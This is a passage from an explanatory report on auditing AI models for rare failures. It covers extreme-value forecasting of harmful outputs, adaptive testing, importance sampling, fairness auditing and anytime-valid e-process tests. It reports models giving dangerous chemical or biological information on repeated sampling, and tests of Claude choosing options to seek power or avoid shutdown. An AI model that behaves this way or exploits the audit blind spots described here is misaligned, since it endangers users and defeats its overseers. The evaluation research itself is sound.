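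A hostile search that finds nothing can also be strong evidence, provided the auditor knows how often such a search succeeds against unsafe models and against acceptable ones. In an example Kaur invented, a search succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed search multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If the search succeeded against 90% of both, a failed search would not change the odds. Developers usually publish only the success rate against their own model, which isn't enough to tell which of these cases applies.

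### Forecasting from near misses

A model that answers a harmful request safely once may answer it harmfully on another try. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models and sampled 10,000 responses to each request. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely response, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 responses per request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%. Some of this increase may come from the automated judge. If a judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 safe responses on average, it would mark about 63% of the requests as harmful even if every response were safe. Still, a request that draws a harmful answer once in 500 tries is clearly different from one that never does, and an auditor can't distinguish them from a single safe answer.

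Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use these differences to forecast failures that a test has not yet produced. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the query produces the behavior. The method has four steps.

1. Draw a set of m queries from the same distribution as real use and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
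3. Take the ten highest scores. About one query in m scores as high as the top one, two in m as high as the next, and so on. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares: ln(share) = aψ + b.
4. To forecast the worst of n queries in use, extend the line to a share of 1/n, giving ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

A straight line on this scale means that the logarithm of p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the institute finds that one medicine question in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−4, and one in 1,000 at least 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the forecast for one question in 10,000 is 10^−2.25, or 0.6%. After three more such steps, the forecast for one in 10 million is 11%. An audit that asked 1,000 of these questions once each would very probably find nothing. Yet if users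 ask 10 million questions a day, the worst question each day has a forecast 11% chance of getting a dangerous answer.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, which gives a straight line at sufficiently extreme values. They expect this family because of an analogy with how language models improve during training, so the case for it depends mainly on whether the forecasts work.

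They forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries gets one response:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This can be high even if every individual probability is low.

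### How accurate were the forecasts?

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 topics, all attempts to get information about dangerous chemicals or biological agents. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base models, the versions before training as assistants. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000. In a separate experiment, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts and multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to seek power or avoid being shut down. They then forecast which system prompts would lead it to choose that option.

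The table shows the average error in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| Forecast | Line through top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, harmful information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries over a threshold, harmful information | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
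| Worst system prompt, multiple choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts over 50%, multiple choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50. The forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The line underestimated the risk, which gives false reassurance, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

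Most of the harmful-information results measure the probability of one sentence or keyword, which the researchers could read from the model's output probabilities. An auditor who sees only responses has to estimate that probability by sampling repeatedly. Jones and colleagues did this in a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 10,000 queries with at least 100 responses to each. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst elicitation probability would exceed one half. But this took at least a million responses. If the institute could send only 1,000 queries in total, it could ask ten questions 100 times each, and would have no scores beyond the ten highest.

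### Has the extrapolation held?

The worst-query forecast has held up only in part. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested it on 85,601 real prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They measured failure as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. For all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where the forecast fell furthest short, the true risk was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

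This was a harsh test, because the line came from only 44 prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used, and taking each model's worst deployment size makes the errors look larger. When the line came from 5,000 prompts and the forecast was for 50,000, the average forecast was too high on four of five other scores, including response length and a toxicity rating. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that several of these scores level off near a maximum while the line keeps rising. On one score, similar to the one in the eleven-model test, the forecast was too low on average with 1,000 prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. An auditor therefore can't treat the forecast as a cautious upper limit, or correct it by always adding the same margin.

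Their analysis separates the causes of error. Chance affects the top ten scores, and with ten points this tends to push the forecast up. The true relationship may also be curved, which can push it either way. The most worrying possibility is that real use includes a rare kind of query that the test set lacks. If such queries make up a share ε of use, the chance that m test queries include none of them while n queries in use include at least one is

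(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^n]

Suppose one medicine question in 10,000 gives a dose in grains, an old unit, and the assistant misreads it. The institute's 1,000 questions have a 90% chance of including none of these, while 10 million conversations would include about 1,000. If the test includes none, the line describes only the other questions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests feeding more accurate elicitation probabilities into the forecast, but making the probabilities more accurate for questions in the test set can't add the missing kind of question.

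Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the forecast's squared error about sixtyfold and also made leaks rarer. The method requires retraining the model, so it is a remedy for providers.

Angell and colleagues report a more favourable result. Using 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests, they closely predicted the worst risk among the other 70%. But the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and because they split the requests at random, rewordings of the same request could appear in both. Their result is weak evidence about extrapolation to a much larger scale. Jones and colleagues extrapolated up to three orders of magnitude beyond their test sets, and the institute would need to extrapolate four, from 1,000 questions to 10 million.

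### Measuring small probabilities directly

Other researchers try to measure rare failures with less extrapolation. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations to make an unsafe copy, sample responses from the copy, and discount each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. A response that is 1,000 times as likely from the copy counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, while 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures. The method requires the model's weights. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports estimates for fine-tuned models that were within a factor of three of the measured rate for 30 of 35 targets. Each target had at least five failures in the reference data.

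*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare failures from prompts and responses alone. The auditor scores each response for severity, for example by its length if the failure is running on far too long. The auditor sends a batch of prompts, keeps those with the most severe responses, generates variations whose responses are at least as severe, and repeats. If the auditor keeps the worst tenth three times and half of the final batch counts as failures, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05%. The paper reports estimates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among other models, with as few as 200 evaluations.

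But their prompts are strings of text fragments that a mathematical rule selects from another model's vocabulary, and the estimates changed substantially when they replaced that model with a different one. Eshra and colleagues say that the figures are for comparing models under the same conditions and don't estimate how often a failure occurs in use. The institute could score doses by how far they exceed the safe maximum, but it would also need a way to generate realistic medicine questions, in the proportions that people ask them, to estimate a failure rate for its users.

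## When does choosing each test from earlier answers beat random sampling?

An auditor who samples at random uses many queries on questions whose answers it could have predicted. If the assistant has already passed 40 difficult dosage questions, the institute learns little by watching it pass an easy one. Adaptive testing avoids such questions, but it requires predictions that are roughly right for the model under test. In Chernoff's procedure, the predictions came from a short list of hypotheses that gave the exact probability of every result. In practice, auditors have to rely on less exact evidence, such as the results of other models.

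### Matching questions to ability

Suppose the institute wants to know how much the assistant knows about medicines in general, and has a bank of 2,000 exam questions. Examiners of human students use item response theory for this, which places test-takers and questions on a single scale. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%.

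A question's Fisher information measures how much its result narrows the estimate of ability. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), which applies the theory to safety tests, gives the formula

I = a²P(1 − P)

If a is 1, a question that the assistant has a 50% chance of passing carries 0.25 units of information, and one that it has a 95% chance of passing carries 0.0475, about a fifth as much. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information, as *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) explains. To bring the standard error down to 0.3, the institute needs 45 questions of the first kind or 234 of the second.

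This is consistent with the earlier example, in which a ten-point gap in pass rates gave more evidence at 99% and 89% than at 55% and 45%. Item response theory compares questions for the same gap in ability, not in pass rates, and a given gap in ability changes pass rates less at the extremes. Raising ability by 0.4 lifts a 50% pass rate to 60%, but a 95% pass rate only to 97%.

The adaptive test starts with a question of medium difficulty. After each answer, the auditor re-estimates the assistant's ability and picks the unused question that is most informative at that estimate. The test stops when the standard error of the ability estimate falls below a chosen limit.

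### How many queries does this save?

In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models on 2,815 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese exam for medical students. More than 40,000 students had answered these questions, so the researchers knew how hard each one was. Every model took the full exam and then an adaptive test that stopped when the standard error of its ability estimate reached 0.3. The adaptive test used 37 questions on average, and its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full exam.

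Random selection would have achieved most of this saving. In a simulation with a slightly looser limit of 0.316, the adaptive test needed 58 questions on average and random selection needed 89. Random selection alone would therefore have cut the exam by 97%, and choosing the questions adaptively would have removed about a third of the remaining questions.

Zheng and colleagues also report that the adaptive test ranked all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full exam, which they attribute to clear gaps between the models. The perfect match is hard to believe, because neighbouring models in the full ranking differ by only 0.08 on average. With standard errors of around 0.3, many of them should have swapped places by chance.

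In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) used results from more than 3,000 models on five public benchmarks and added a parameter for lucky guesses. They set aside a tenth of the models for testing. The table compares their adaptive test with 100 random questions on three of the benchmarks. Each error is the average difference from the full-benchmark result. Ability runs from about −3 to 3, and accuracy is the percentage of questions answered correctly.

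| Benchmark | Adaptive questions | Ability error, adaptive | Ability error, random | Accuracy error, adaptive | Accuracy error, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |

The paper claims that the adaptive test needs up to 90% fewer questions than the full benchmark. Compared with a random sample of 100 questions, it used 30 to 59 fewer. It estimated ability better than the random sample on all three benchmarks, but estimated accuracy only about as well. If the institute wants to report what share of medicine questions the assistant gets right, adaptive testing might halve the number of queries.

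The institute should also be wary of the stopping rule. These tests were meant to stop at a standard error of 0.1, which implies an average error of about 0.08, but on WinoGrande and HellaSwag the average error was nearly twice that. Some of the difference may be because Li and colleagues used different formulas for the short and full tests. But the standard error is also calculated as if the fitted curves were correct for the model under test, so the auditor can't use it to tell when they are wrong.

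### When the new model is unlike the old ones

Fitting the curves requires answers to every question from many test-takers. If the institute used 100 other models, its bank of 2,000 questions would require 200,000 queries before the audit began. That might be worthwhile for a bank that many auditors share, but *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that new or safety-critical tasks may have no such bank.

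Li and colleagues checked whether curves fitted to older models work for newer ones. They fitted the curves for ARC, a set of science questions, to models released before May 2024, then tested 322 later models. The average error rose from 0.084 to 0.126 for ability and from 3.2 to 4.4 points for accuracy. When they left out every model in the Mixtral family, which has an unusual architecture, the errors were 0.091 for ability and 4.4 points for accuracy. These increases are modest, but all the models came from one public leaderboard. A commercial assistant with hidden instructions and a safety filter could differ from these models much more than they differ from each other.

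An auditor facing an unfamiliar model may do best to collect some results from it first. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes an attempt to predict the benchmark scores of 27 newly released models from those of older models. Adding a few scores from each new model improved the predictions more than adding more older models did.

For a safety audit, the worst weakness of item response theory is that it steers the auditor away from easy questions. Suppose a strong assistant should pass a basic dosage question 99.9% of the time. That question carries about 0.001 units of information, 1/250 as much as an equally discriminating question the assistant should pass half the time, so the auditor will almost never ask it. If the assistant misreads doses in grains, even in simple questions, an adaptive test could skip every question that would reveal the problem. A random sample would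 include such questions about as often as they occur in the bank. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that language models can answer complex questions correctly and still lack basic knowledge that matters for safety.

### Correcting an average for uneven sampling

An adaptive auditor can't simply report the share of correct answers, because the questions were deliberately picked as ones the model might fail. In the medical study, 25 of the 38 models scored lower on the adaptive test than on the full exam. Item response theory avoids this problem by converting the ability estimate into an expected score, but the conversion also relies on the fitted curves. An auditor who doesn't trust the curves can choose questions unevenly and weight the results to compensate.

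This is importance sampling, which the institute used earlier on its 500 questions about small children and 500 about adults. Suppose questions about children make up 2% of real use, and the assistant gives a dangerous answer to 10% of them and to 0.1% of questions about adults. Each failure on a question about children counts as 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, and each failure on a question about adults counts as 0.98/0.5, or 1.96. The expected weighted total is 2.98 failures per 1,000 questions, which matches the true rate of about 0.3%. Without the weights, the average would be about 5%.

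Weighting removes the bias no matter how the institute divides its queries, but the division affects how much the estimate varies from one audit to the next. The table shows the estimate's standard deviation, in percentage points, for 1,000 queries.

| Questions about children | Questions about adults | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 980 | 0.17 |
| 162 | 838 | 0.12 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.14 |
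| 900 | 100 | 0.31 |

The first row has the same mix as real use. The second uses Neyman allocation, the best possible division, which samples each group in proportion to its share of use multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. Random sampling would need more than twice as many queries to match it. The last row is much worse than random sampling, because each failure among the 100 adult questions counts as almost ten. The institute had good reason to suspect problems with children's doses, but devoting too many of its queries to them would have made its estimate less precise.

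An auditor doesn't know these standard deviations in advance, so it must approximate the best division, as *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) does. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version in which the auditor draws questions one at a time and changes the probabilities as it goes. A second model predicts which questions the model under test will do badly on, and the auditor makes those more likely to be drawn. A formula called the levelled unbiased risk estimator then weights each result to correct for the uneven probabilities.

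Poor predictions make this estimate noisier, but they don't bias it as long as every question has some chance of being selected. If the auditor always picks the most informative question, the others have no chance, and weighting can't correct for their absence. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, also warns that an adaptively chosen subset may no longer represent the whole benchmark.

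### Asking where candidate models disagree

An auditor can also make predictions by keeping a version space, the set of candidate models that agree with every answer seen so far. Suppose the assistant refuses dosage questions about children below a certain weight, and the institute is considering 64 possible cut-offs. Asking about a weight in the middle of the remaining cut-offs rules out half of them. Six such queries leave one candidate, while six random weights would leave about 15 on average.

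Suppose instead that the assistant gives dangerous answers about exactly one of 64 medicines. Each safe answer rules out only one candidate, whichever medicine the institute asks about, so choosing each question from earlier answers is no better than going through the medicines in random order.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, make a related point about audits that compare groups of people. Their "star number" is roughly the number of inputs for which a candidate model could differ from a reference model on that input alone. The minimum number of queries grows with the star number until it reaches about 1/(2ε), where ε is the error the auditor will accept. An auditor who can't rule out isolated exceptions therefore has less to gain from adapting. A provider that can change its answers during the audit may remove the advantage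 altogether.

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) applies the version-space idea to language models with a method called BAFA, the Bounded Active Fairness Auditor. BAFA checks whether a scoring system works equally well for two groups by estimating the gap between the two groups' AUCs. For a toxicity detector, the AUC is the chance that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random harmless one.

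1. Query a small starting sample and record the scores.
2. Train two copies of BERT, a small, older language model, to match all the scores so far within a tolerance. Push one copy toward the largest possible gap between the groups and the other toward the smallest.
3. Treat the two gaps as upper and lower bounds and take the midpoint as the estimate. Stop if the bounds are close enough.
4. Otherwise, query the texts on which the two copies disagree most, and return to the second step.

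The auditor needs a pool of texts for which it already knows the correct label and the group.

Hartmann and colleagues tried this on two systems, with about 50,000 texts for each. The first was a hate-speech detector that they had deliberately biased, with an AUC gap of about 0.14. The second was GPT-4.1-mini, which guessed people's occupations from short biographies and stated its confidence. Its gap between men and women was 0.02 to 0.045.

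The table shows how many queries each method needed before its average error over 20 runs fell below a target. Stratified sampling draws randomly within each group and label. The middle method fits BERT models similarly to BAFA but uses a stratified sample instead of choosing its queries.

| System and target error | Stratified sampling | Fitted models, no choice of queries | BAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
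| Hate speech, 0.02 | 5,956 | 457 | 144 |
| Hate speech, 0.05 | 452 | 137 | 80 |
| Biographies, 0.02 | 1,748 | 512 | 340 |
| Biographies, 0.05 | 212 | 210 | 148 |

The paper's main result is the 41-fold reduction in queries in the top row. Most of it comes from fitting the models, which cuts the number of queries by a factor of 13. Choosing the queries cuts it by a further factor of 3. For the biographies, at the same target, the factors are 3.4 and 1.5. All of these figures are rough; in the top row, for example, the 95% interval for stratified sampling runs from 1,268 to 7,652 queries.

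Researchers have found similar patterns elsewhere. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) greatly improved existing methods for predicting a full benchmark score from a few questions, just by changing the formula that turns the answers into a prediction. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to rank AI agents with few tests. The Elo system from chess was consistently reliable, and the study's batch version of Elo picks tasks and agents at random. Before building an adaptive system, an auditor should see how much they gain by analysing a random sample better.

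In the biography audit, BAFA's estimates were less accurate and more variable than those from ordinary sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that this is because BERT is so unlike GPT-4.1-mini, and note that ordinary sampling is less noisy early on when the gap is small. By 250 queries BAFA was more accurate, with an average error of 0.022 against 0.043 for stratified sampling. If the institute could run only 100 queries for a question like this, it should sample at random.

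The target of 0.05 is too loose to be useful for the biographies, because an auditor who reported no gap would have been within 0.05 of the truth. Even an error of 0.02 may be too large to tell whether there is a gap. The researchers could also measure the error directly because they knew the true gap, whereas a real auditor would have to rely on BAFA's bounds. These bounds contained the true gap more than 95% of the time for hate speech, but less often for the biographies. The researchers advise treating the bounds as a rough guide when the fitted model and the audited one have different architectures.

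Sometimes scoring the answers takes longer than collecting them. The institute can collect thousands of answers overnight, but its pharmacist may have time to check only 100. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding the best of several models. All the models answer every question first, so the method saves no queries. An expert then checks the questions on which the leading candidates' answers differ most, since a question that they all answer alike can't show which is better. On each of 23 datasets, this needed fewer expert checks than the best alternative, by up to 82%.

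### Checking a model's stated confidence

In theory, active testing can help even more when the auditor wants to know whether a model's confidence is justified. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Its calibration error is the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, works out how fast an auditor's uncertainty about this error can shrink. For random sampling and active testing respectively, it is of the order of

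(Lε/m)^(1/3) and (ε/m)^(1/2)

Here m is the number of answers the auditor has checked, and ε is the share of the model's answers that are wrong. L limits how quickly the gap between confidence and accuracy can change. If L is 2, the gap can change by at most 0.02 between 80% and 81% confidence.

The cube root comes from a trade-off in bin width. With random sampling, the auditor sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin. Wide bins can hide errors, because overconfidence at one end may cancel underconfidence at the other. Narrow bins contain too few answers to measure accuracy well. With B bins, cancellation contributes an error of about L/B and having few answers per bin contributes about √(εB/m). These are equal when B is (L²m/ε)^(1/3), which gives the formula for random sampling.

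An active auditor first finds the ranges of confidence where the model is overconfident and those where it is underconfident. It can then pool the answers within each range without overconfidence and underconfidence cancelling out, so L drops out of the formula. Suppose 1% of answers are wrong, L is 1, and the auditor wants to measure a calibration error of 1%. Ignoring constant factors, an auditor needs 10,000 checked answers with random sampling and 100 with active testing.

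Wang gives an example in which L is 2.5, m is 10,000 and ε is 0.16, and says active testing is about five times more efficient. The paper's formulas give errors of 0.034 and 0.004, a ratio of about 8.5. Neither figure is a reliable forecast, since the formulas leave out constant factors.

The paper is a preprint by a single author. Its proof that random sampling can do no better leaves a logarithmic gap, so the cube-root rate is not quite settled. The evidence from real models is encouraging but limited. Wang compared the two approaches on three models using MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 questions. With 2,000 checked answers, active testing gave errors between 0.008 and 0.009 for all three models, although their estimated values of L ranged from 1.4 to 2.5.

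The result concerns calibration, and a perfectly calibrated model can still be dangerous. The medicine assistant would be perfectly calibrated if it recommended a dangerous dose one time in ten and always reported 90% confidence. The auditor also has to choose questions according to the model's confidence, which the auditor usually can't know until the model has answered. For the institute, this kind of active testing would reduce the number of answers the pharmacist has to check, but it might not reduce the number of queries.

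## Which conclusions survive when the auditor picks tests and stops as it goes?

An auditor who chooses each test based on earlier answers will often use those answers to decide when to stop as well. To save time, the institute may reasonably want to publish at once if its first 300 results look bad, or send another 200 queries if they look borderline. But its rule of objecting at 16 failures in 1,000 has a false-alarm rate of 5% only if the institute applies it once, at the end.

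### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as bad as the one observed, if the provider's claim is true. Auditors commonly reject the claim when the p-value is 5% or less. Suppose the provider claims that the assistant answers at least 80% of medicine questions correctly, and the true figure is exactly 80%. After 10 queries, five wrong answers are enough for a p-value below 5%, and at least that many occur by chance in 3.3% of audits. After 20 queries, it takes eight wrong answers, and at least that many occur by chance in 3.2% of audits. An auditor that checks only once, after either 10 or 20 queries, therefore wrongly rejects the claim less than 5% of the time. If it checks at both points and rejects the claim when either result is significant, it does so wrongly in 5.2% of audits.

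The second look adds less than 3.2% because some audits that look bad after 20 queries already looked bad after 10, but every extra look still raises the false-alarm rate. Klim McPherson showed in 1974 that ten looks raise a 5% rate to nearly 20% (recounted in Gluud and Thorlund, *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, 2025). In an example in Miller's *How Not To Run an A/B Test* (2010), testing after every observation raises it to 26.1%. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) studied companies that compare two versions of a web page and watch the p-value on a dashboard. The false-alarm rate had more than doubled by 10,000 observations. Someone who keeps testing forever will eventually get a significant result even when there is nothing to find.

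Statisticians sometimes call testing until the result becomes significant "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, point out that readers may be unable to detect it from the data. Eight wrong answers in 20 look the same whether the institute planned to send 20 queries or stopped there because the result had just become significant.

McPherson's remedy was a stricter threshold. An auditor who checks the results ten times can keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% by objecting only when a p-value is below 1.07%. But the auditor has to fix the number and timing of the checks in advance, which is usually impossible when following up leads as they appear.

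### Evidence that allows for early stopping

An e-process is a running measure of evidence against a claim that stays valid whenever the auditor stops. Suppose the provider claims a score of at least 80% on every large group of medicine questions, and the institute suspects that the assistant gets only about 60% of questions about small children right. The institute starts with evidence of 1. After each answer, it multiplies the evidence by the probability of that answer at a score of 60%, divided by its probability at 80%:

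- a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.4/0.2, or 2
- a correct answer multiplies it by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75

To keep its false-alarm rate at or below 5%, the institute objects when the evidence reaches 1/0.05, or 20. Four wrong answers in a row bring the evidence to 16, and a fifth brings it to 32.

If the true score is exactly 80%, the expected multiplier is

0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1

At higher scores it is below 1 (for example, 0.875 at 90%). So if the provider's claim is true, the expected evidence never rises above 1, no matter which group the institute tests next or when it stops.

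If the claim is true, at most one audit in 20 can ever reach evidence of 20. This result, called Ville's inequality, limits false alarms. If more than one audit in 20 reached 20 and each stopped at that moment, those audits alone would bring the average evidence over all audits above 1, since evidence can't be negative. That would contradict the previous paragraph. The institute used the same kind of ratio to tell the large model from the cheap one, so it could safely stop at odds of 100 to 1.

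*The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) explains that the limit still holds if the institute stops because it runs out of money, or if someone else ends the audit for unknown reasons, as long as the decision to stop doesn't depend on future answers. The institute may also change its guess of 60% during the audit, but it must choose the new figure before it sees the next answer.

How quickly the evidence grows depends on the group's true score. Each figure in the table is ln 20 divided by the average change in the logarithm of the evidence. The actual averages are slightly higher because the last wrong answer usually takes the evidence past 20.

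| True score | Average change per query | Queries to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.301 | 10 |
| 50% | +0.203 | 15 |
| 60% | +0.105 | 29 |
| 70% | +0.007 | 456 |
| 75% | −0.042 | evidence tends to shrink |

A score of 75% for a group breaks the provider's promise, but the institute would probably never prove the breach by betting on 60%. If it bet on 75% instead, it would need about 400 queries.

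### What the flexibility costs

Checking results before all the queries are in can save queries if the test is designed to allow it. Ramdas and Wang simulated a test of whether a coin was fair or landed heads 60% of the time, with a 5% limit on each kind of error. A test with a fixed number of tosses needed 280. A sequential test, which stopped when the evidence reached 20 or fell to 0.05, needed an average of about 138 tosses if the coin was fair and 139 if it was biased. When the true rate was 55%, between the two hypotheses, the average rose to 235.

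The limit of 20 is slightly stricter than necessary. In the institute's example, the evidence is below 20 before the last wrong answer doubles it, so it ends between 20 and 40. The true false-alarm rate at a score of exactly 80% is therefore between 2.5% and 5%. According to *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026), an auditor who commits to a maximum number of queries can use a lower limit and still stop early, but may lose the guarantee by continuing past the maximum. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that an auditor who can plan every look in advance may also do better with a method like McPherson's.

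An auditor can multiply the evidence from separate rounds. If the institute reached 6 in March and a new round in June gives 4, it has 24 and can object. If the provider replaced the model between the two rounds, the 24 would be evidence against the claim that both versions met the standard, but it wouldn't show which one had failed.

Testing many claims at once is a bigger problem, and Cen and Alur list it among the limitations of their framework. If the institute tests 20 true claims, and the tests are independent with a 5% false-alarm rate each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Johari and colleagues show that the usual correction, dividing the 5% by the number of claims, still works when the auditor stops early. With 20 claims, the limit for each rises from 20 to 400, which doubles the number of queries needed.

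The institute can't use the same record to estimate how often the assistant fails. If it stops after five wrong answers in a row, the observed score is 0%, though the true score might be 50%. To report a figure, it should draw a new random sample from the group it has found.

### The model's null and the auditor's null

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies e-processes to audits in which the auditor hunts for weak spots and may be able to check only 10 to 50 answers. The method tests two null hypotheses in the same audit, each a claim presumed true until the evidence against it is strong enough.

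The null hypothesis is that the model scores at least q on every group that makes up at least a share ε of its use. Zhou and colleagues set ε at 5% in their experiments. The auditor picks a group, draws a random query from it, scores the answer and updates the evidence against the null. It can then switch to another group. If the null is true, each test multiplies the evidence by at most 1 on average, whichever group the auditor picks, so the auditor doesn't need to correct for the number of groups it tries.

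The random draw is essential. If the institute writes the most confusing question it can about children's doses, a wrong answer is evidence about confusing questions, which may make up much less than 5% of use. Zhou and colleagues similarly warn that auditors who generate their own queries may have found a real weakness, but in a smaller group than the null hypothesis covers.

A group can be any set of queries, even one that nobody would recognise as a topic, so the null is stricter than it sounds. Suppose the assistant always gives the same answer to the same question, and gets 2% of questions wrong. Those questions plus another 3% that it gets right form a group of 5% with a score of 60%, so it is false that the assistant scores at least 80% in every such group. But the auditor has to find the group before it sees the answers, so rejecting the null shows that the failures follow some pattern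 the auditor could predict.

The auditor sets a search budget of m queries in advance. Its null hypothesis is that the search picks only failing groups from query m onward. If the evidence against this hypothesis reaches 20, the system passes the audit.

Zhou and colleagues prove that an auditor can't usefully test this null before query m, because until then a search that will never find anything can produce the same record as one that is about to succeed. From query m onward, the auditor accumulates evidence in the other direction. With a threshold of 80% and an alternative of 90%, each correct answer multiplies that evidence by 1.125 and each wrong answer halves it. The system can then pass after 26 correct answers in a row, or after about 39 queries on average if it scores 95% on the groups the search picks.

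The two null hypotheses can't both be true, because if the search has settled on failing groups, then failing groups exist. The auditor can therefore run both tests at the 5% level without raising the overall false-alarm rate above 5%.

But passing is a weak result, because the auditor's null is false as soon as the search picks one satisfactory group after query m. If the institute comes across a failing group at query 30, leaves it before the evidence reaches 20, and spends the rest of the audit on groups where the assistant does well, the assistant could still pass.

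### How the method performed

Zhou and colleagues' main experiment used 448 difficult multiple-choice science questions with simulated results, so they knew where the failures were. The threshold was 85%. In three versions, the simulated system did badly at chemistry, scoring 25–40%, 50–75% or 60–77% depending on the version and the level of the question. In a fourth, it scored 92–96% at chemistry and had no failing group. For each setting, they ran 100 audits of up to 250 answers each and started testing the auditor's null hypothesis at query 40.

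The adaptive auditor retrained a small neural network after every answer to predict which questions the system would get wrong. If the predicted scores for the worst 5% of questions were below the threshold, the auditor sampled from those questions. Otherwise, it sampled more widely.

An auditor that already knows where the failure is can prove it with 15 to 25 answers. The adaptive auditor has to find it first, and correct answers during that search lower its evidence. Suppose the institute spends 60 queries on groups where the assistant scores 90%, and then finds one where it scores 50%. By then its evidence has fallen to about 0.00001, so it needs about 71 more queries to reach 20. To avoid this setback, an auditor can divide its initial evidence among many possible starting points. If it reserves 1% for a test that begins at query 61, that part needs to grow 2,000-fold to reach 20, which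 takes about 37 queries.

Zhou and colleagues compared four e-processes. The one that found failures most often used this division and re-estimated the failure rate as it went. Dividing the evidence made little difference when the alternative hypothesis stayed fixed.

Zhou and colleagues also tried two search plans fixed in advance. One sampled evenly across subjects and levels, and the other used predictions from a model trained on 30 extra answers. Both had little power to find the chemistry failure, so they often passed systems that had it. Zhou and colleagues point out that these passes are mathematically correct, because the system did pass that search, but people could mistake them for proof of robustness. For the system without a failing group, no method reported a failure. The better searches took longer to pass it because they kept testing the places where it did worst.

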